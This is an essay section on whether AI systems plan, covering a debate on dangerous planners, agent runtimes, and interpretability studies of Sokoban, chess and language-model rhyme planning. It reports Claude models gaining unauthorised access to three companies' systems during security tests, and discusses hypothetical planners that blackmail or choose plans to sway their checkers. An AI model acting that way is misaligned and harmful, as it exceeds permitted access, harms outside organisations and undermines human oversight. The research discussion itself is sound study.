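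Raymond Arnold's dialogue with John Wentworth starts from a list of all possible plans and gives a reason to doubt that people could simply reject the bad ones. Wentworth's character says that most possible plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve gaining power or resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. He contrasts this with what people imagine, which is asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Arnold adds that people might not recognise the harmful plans, and would have to read many plans before they found a good one. Training the system to produce plans that look reasonable might only make the harm harder to see.

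Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" in this argument with tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster, through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked what makes curing cancer more like that than like winning at chess.

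One commenter answered that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter pointed out that even chess isn't safe if the planner has information about more than the board. It might recommend asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so that he realises his affair has been discovered and loses on purpose. Ngo accepted that such methods could win more reliably. But he was asking which tasks an AI that people can build could do safely, and a program can play chess very well without blackmail.

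The chess case suggests that what a system models and which options it considers can matter more than its actuators. A chess program with a robot arm won't plan blackmail, because it has no information about people and its only options are chess moves. A system with detailed information about people might plan it even if it can only print text. So Yudkowsky and Wentworth seem right that removing a system's actuators doesn't by itself make it safe, and Ngo seems right that a system can search effectively without being dangerous.

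However, their argument is mainly about danger and doesn't show that a system that prints plans is internally consequentialist. The time machine's outputs would be as dangerous as any planner's, yet it makes no predictions. A route planner does predict what would happen if someone drove the route, but not what would happen if it displayed the route. A system that predicted how its readers would react to each possible text, and chose a text based on those reactions, would be selecting its own outputs by their consequences. It would also be more worrying, because it could choose a plan for its effect on the people meant to check it.

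### One language model with and without tools

Developers use the same language models with and without actuators, which makes them a good practical case. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides a typical AI agent into three parts. The *predictive core* is a language model that produces text. The *runtime* is ordinary software that writes the prompts, stores the memory, and controls when the agent stops or tries again. The tools carry out commands such as searching the web or running code. When the model writes a command, the runtime sends it to a tool and adds the result to the next prompt. The Cartesian cut is the boundary between the model and the runtime. The name comes from Descartes' division between mind and body, but here it refers only to how engineers build these agents.

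Suppose a user tells a model that a room is at 14 degrees and the dial is set to 20, and the model answers "heat". In a chat window, this is advice. If a runtime treats the word as a command and turns on a heater, the model has become part of a thermostat. If the weights and the prompt are the same in both cases, so are the activations that lead to the answer, and the model chose the word by the same internal process. The first difference for the model is in the next prompt, which reports a warmer room only if the heater ran.

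In practice, giving a model tools usually changes its prompt too, because the runtime lists the available tools there. The model may compute something different when its prompt indicates that its outputs will have effects. To isolate the effect of the tools themselves, researchers would have to keep the prompt fixed while connecting or disconnecting the tools.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also describes how small changes to the format of prompts or stored memories can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Poor runtime software can make a model look less capable than it is, and a minor improvement to that software can produce a large jump in ability. Testing a model in one runtime is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave in another. The runtime can also add search. If it prompts a model for five plans, has the model predict the result of each and carries out the best, the agent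 selects plans by their predicted consequences, whether or not the model compares anything in a single pass.

Kenton and colleagues' test is also harder to apply to these agents than to a thermostat. Suppose again that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. After the model answers "heat", its next prompt shows that the temperature has fallen to 12 degrees, and the model may switch to "cool" although its weights are frozen. The model has adapted its policy if we treat each temperature reading as a separate decision, but if we treat the whole session as the input, it has followed one fixed policy that takes earlier results into account. Either way, it can recover only if the runtime includes those results in the prompt.

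Developers can instead keep people between a model's outputs and their effects. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists this as one of three ways to design AI systems and describes it as useful for planning and checking work. But it warns that such a system may still gain control through persuasion, bad advice or overreliance. The hotel employee who follows every instruction on the thermostat website is a harmless example.

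A model can also have false information about what its outputs control. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In a later review, Anthropic counted four such incidents and explained that Claude's instructions had described its surroundings as a simulation without internet access. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 noted in two of four runs that its target seemed genuine, but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) reports that a newer test model stopped after realising that its target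 was real. Opus 4.7 resembles the rewired walker because it kept acting on a false account of what its outputs did. The newer model changed its behaviour once it had evidence that its outputs affected the real world, which is the kind of change that Kenton and colleagues look for. But it could have stopped either because it predicted the harm it would do or because it had learned a rule against attacking real targets.

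## What experiments on trained networks show

Researchers would need to examine the newer Claude model's activations to find out why it stopped. The closest experiments looked for planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess, and in language models that write rhyming verse.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the direction a box will move next, from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the right answer for each, and adjust the probe until it gives that answer from the activations alone. In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations while the network is running to see how the output changes. They may set an activation to zero, add something to it, or use *activation patching*, which replaces it with its value from a run on a different input.

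A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the quantity in the way its name suggests. In the small network, for example, a probe could read a remaining distance from neuron A, although the network doesn't use that distance to compare steps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) explains that to show that a network uses some information, researchers must change the activations so that the probe's answer changes, then check that the behaviour changes to match.

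Even a system that passes both tests may not be planning. If the walker is at 1 and its target is 4, the sign version computes y − x = 3, and it will step right three more times. A probe could read those future steps from the number 3, and an engineer who changed the number to −3 would make the walker step left. Yet the sign version computes only its next step. Here, a probe that received x and y directly would do just as well, which reveals the problem. Researchers therefore compare their probes with others that read the raw input or a network with random weights. These comparisons also help show whether a probe is computing the answer itself, as an unrestricted alignment map can.

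Both methods involve human labels. For a probe, people choose the quantity and supply its value for every training input. For an intervention, they choose which activations to change and which changes in the output count as success. But the effect of an intervention doesn't depend on how people label it. If adding certain numbers to certain activations changes the output from 3 to 1, it does so whether or not anyone calls those numbers "push the box left".

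### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search program. They argued that it behaved as if it planned. The network keeps some of its activations from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move.

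Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They count a system as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. For each square of the board, they trained probes to read the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each.

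The right answers for the probes came from what happened in the rest of the level, so the probes would be just as accurate if someone replaced "up" with "G0034" throughout. The answers still depend on what the outputs control, because under different rules the same outputs would move the boxes differently.

The network's activations form grids that match the board, and each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that used the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. The network had apparently already moved the relevant information about the rest of the board into each square's activations.

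Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. The routes were for the player walking to the boxes in some levels and for a box in others. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. They then added the numbers for "never" along the short route and the numbers for one direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added numbers from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

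| Layer | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, but on average they were well below those of the trained probes. The researchers wrote in only the first direction of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest. This is good evidence that the network's moves depend on a route it constructs. The researchers give only examples as evidence that it evaluates routes. In one, the probes first show a direct route for a box and then, after more computation, a longer route that avoids an obstacle.

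Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of the test on difficult standard levels, using about 24,000 data points. Their attempts to change the direction of a box succeeded 49.3% of the time. Attempts sometimes seemed to fail because the new direction would have trapped the box, so they also counted how often at least one alternative direction that didn't obviously trap it worked, which was 82.5%. The probe for the player's path predicted that path fairly well, but interventions based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

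That is far below the 90% or more in the levels Bush and colleagues designed. The networks and intervention methods differed, but the difference in levels may also explain part of the gap. A later study of the mechanism found that the activations for the player's path affect the output only when the player isn't pushing a box. In the designed levels, the player had to choose a route before reaching any boxes.

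When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A system that only replayed a stored sequence of moves could not have done this.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues found that their network solved more levels if it first received the same picture several times while the game ignored its outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this in their own network, which has 1.29 million weights. Six of these *thinking steps* raised its success rate by 4.7%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the Sokoban studies, explained on the podcast AXRP that this is a net gain, because with the thinking steps the network also fails some levels it would otherwise have solved.

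The probes show that, over the thinking steps, the plan grows longer and predicts the network's later moves more accurately. The extra time helps most in levels with long solutions and in levels where the network would otherwise push the first box too early and block the others.

During a thinking step, the network is much like the stepping program with its motor unplugged. Its outputs do nothing, but it keeps improving the plan. Bush and colleagues also found plans forming in levels with no player on the board. So the process that builds the plan doesn't need a working actuator while it runs, although the researchers know it's a plan for moving boxes only because of what the outputs do in normal play.

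The network can also get more time without anyone's help. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs a little reward. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these circles and found several signs that they give the network time to compute:

- The plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and improved faster during the circle than at comparable times.
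- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with a cheaper option to stand still, it used that option in place of many of the circles.

The experiments show that walking in circles gives the network more time to think, but not that the network predicts this benefit. The circling could come from foresight about its own thinking, but training would also reward a simple habit of walking in circles whenever the plan is unsettled, which requires no such prediction.

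Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for search among whole or partial plans and didn't find it. No probe could read a value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would have to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't choose among plans by their predicted values.

In the interview, Garriga-Alonso said he had hoped to find that a planner computes a number for each possible future and that the best number determines the action. He thought researchers could recognise this pattern even without knowing what the futures were or how the network scored them. Such a test would be attractive for a network whose parts haven't been labelled. But the receiver that decodes voltages would also pass, because it too picks the best of several numbers. Garriga-Alonso expected the pattern to occur in many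 other circumstances, and suggested cataloguing the instances to see whether they do something coherent together.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described part of the mechanism instead of relying on probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, which are grids of activations, and found 59 that store the future paths of the player or the boxes. For example, a high number at one square of a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right.

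Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and its target is on square 5. The player must push it right from squares 2, 3 and 4. In simplified terms, the network first activates the "right" channel at square 2, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. Weights that the researchers call *plan extension kernels* then spread the activity one square forwards from the box and one square backwards from the target, so the two ends meet at square 3.

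Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers. The same kernels carry these numbers back along a route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route grow. If two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only one route stays active. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

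To check that the network relies on these channels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the channels directly also controlled the network's moves slightly better than the earlier box probes had, and much better than the player probes. Those probes had given weight to channels that only varied along with the plan.

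The kernels contain part of a world model, because they mark the square that a push would lead to and don't extend routes into walls. They can also be edited separately from the targets. The network trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying the kernels by 1.4 let it keep longer routes stable and solve a 40×40 level. This comes close to meeting the separate-variation test, since the edit changed how far routes could grow without changing where they should end.

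Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function, because activity spreads from the targets and helps decide which route the network chooses. But the activity doesn't measure how good a result would be. Each step reduced the reward in training, but longer routes do not get lower activity values. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

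The network compares partial routes, but it isn't clear that it gives each predicted outcome a score, which the earlier definition of search requires. It fits Arbital's definition of a consequentialist more easily, because that definition allows a system to work backwards from an outcome to an action. The network keeps or drops a route largely based on whether its own rules of movement connect a box to a target. This dependence on its movement rules is much stronger evidence of internal consequentialism than accurate probes alone would be.

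If every name were removed, a researcher would still find channels in which activity spreads by one square, stops at certain places and suppresses activity in other channels. However, the chain of squares from a box to a target could show where the box will be pushed, or it could record how somebody pulled the box from the target to where it is now. The first reading is favoured because the next output pushes the box along the chain, and the next picture shows the box one square further on.

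The main findings also held in four other networks with the same design. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a network playing a small version of Pac-Man. But the original design gives each square its own activations, which suits a game played on a grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

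### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Leela network, run without its search program, looks ahead to later moves when it chooses the next one. They used puzzles with one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent the second. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, leaving about 22,500.

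Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied one square's activations from the run on the changed position into the run on the original.

In one middle layer, patching the square where the third move would end had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move ends, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

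Some of this information moves between squares through parts of Leela called attention heads. One head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18%. A probe correctly identified the third move's destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

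The researchers needed the published solution to each puzzle to decide which square to label "the third move". Without it, they would have known that one square mattered, but not that it had anything to do with a future move. Other parts of the network are easier to recognise without such labels. Dozens of attention heads connect squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves, and the knight's pattern is so distinctive that it would probably fit little else. When the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information onwards from the square it moves to, the probability of the correct first move fell greatly in 60% of the puzzles tested.

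Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to require looking ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela represents several, as a system that compares options should.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) selected 609 puzzles in which the chess network Leela gave two first moves a probability of around one half each. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it were weighing the two lines against each other. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe's accuracy was considerably lower for the seventh.

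But these effects varied greatly with the type of position. Some attention heads mattered mainly when a checkmate was near, and others when it wasn't. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect of their own in any type of puzzle, although probes could detect them. This is odd if the network is forecasting consequences, because the result of a chess move depends on the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious. Cruz says he can't determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

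In these experiments, the researchers compared each of the network's outputs with the known solution and did not use the outputs to play a game. In a chess engine, the same outputs guide a search program, which then chooses the move. Given the same position, the network does the same look-ahead in both cases.

### Solutions that never become moves

To study how later layers override Leela's look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took the network's last step, which turns activations into a choice of move, and applied it to the activations of earlier layers. This shows which move the network would output if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong.

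The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers then selected the puzzles in which patching had confirmed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of them, setting one number to zero in the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified moved the correct move out of first place.

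Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its later layers favour safe play. When they changed the activations of one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The name "safety" comes from human-written scoring rules in an old version of Stockfish. The network may not divide up positions in the same way, but the improvement doesn't depend on the name.

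Leela also estimates who will win. If someone runs the network on the position after the correct move and the position after the move it chose, its estimates favour the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles. A program that compared the two estimates would usually have played the correct move, but the network chooses in a single pass without making this comparison.

So a forecast can affect an output without determining it. In these puzzles, the future moves are present in the activations and raise the probability of the correct first move, but something else determines which move gets the highest probability. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move. The training objective doesn't explain the preference for the safe move, because the search that Leela learned to imitate would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct one, on average.

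Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models. Correct answers sometimes appear in the middle layers, but later layers override them when the prompt contains false examples or when the model tends to agree with its user.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming poetry. The model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, but they found that before it begins a line, it already represents words that could rhyme at the end, and that these candidates shape the whole line. In their example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word without much forethought.

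In a forum discussion, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives an example of what they call planning on a very small scale. When asked what to call a person who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" rather than "A", it has to work out that the next word will begin with a vowel.

These examples can be read in two ways, like the walker and the receiver that decodes voltages. A language model first learns by predicting text that people have already written. If a poet has set up a rhyme with "rabbit", guessing that "rabbit" is coming helps the model predict the words before it. The model's outputs can't change the text during this training, so its guess is about what the poet did. When the model later writes its own poem, each word it outputs becomes part of its next input, so the same guess helps bring about the ending it predicts.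 The weights and activations could be identical in both cases, so finding "rabbit" with a probe doesn't show whether the model is choosing a rhyme or predicting someone else's.

If later text counts as a consequence of earlier words, a model that writes "An" so that it can then write "astronomer" is selecting an output for its consequences. But those consequences are in the model's own text, so the example doesn't show whether the model forecasts the effect on a reader.

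### Rhymes that are present but unused

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning for a rhyme into two parts. In *forward planning*, a representation of the rhyme appears by the end of the first line. In *backward planning*, the words in the middle of the second line lead towards that rhyme. A model could do the first without the second, by representing the rhyme early but not using it until the last word. To show that the rhyme shapes the line, researchers need to change the rhyme and see whether the earlier words change too.

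The study tested 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Steering them by adding an average difference in activations changed both forward and backward planning in models of all sizes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) included a stricter baseline. Language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so two versions of a line may differ without any intervention. The researchers changed the activations that represent a rhyme and measured how soon the new line departed from the original. The intervention changed the words before the rhyme more than random choice did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion. This is evidence that the rhyme affects the words leading up to it in the larger models, and a reason to doubt that it does so in the smaller ones.

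Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, report a more negative result. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. At the line break in a rhyming couplet, probes could detect the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information to produce the rhyme. In every other model, patching at the line break had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, which is still in their input when they reach the end of the second.

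This seems to conflict with the finding that steering worked in all 23 models, but the two methods test different things. Patching replaces information already at the line break, so it tests whether the model normally depends on that information there. Steering adds a signal that the model might never have produced by itself. A model could respond to an added plan even if it usually works without one, just as the receiver would steer a walker if an engineer connected it to the motor. The studies also used different models and methods, so this may not be the whole explanation.

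Ma and Rui found that at about layer 30, Gemma-3-27B stops depending on the first line's last word and starts depending on what it has stored at the line break. Five attention heads account for about 90% of its capacity to carry the rhyme to the line break. With probes alone, they would have found the same apparent plan in models that made almost no use of it. All of these tests used tasks in which the ending is unusually constrained. A rhyme limits the last word before the line begins, and most prose has no such limit. The Gemma result shows that a language model can come to rely on a stored rhyme, but it doesn't show that the model plans ordinary sentences this way.
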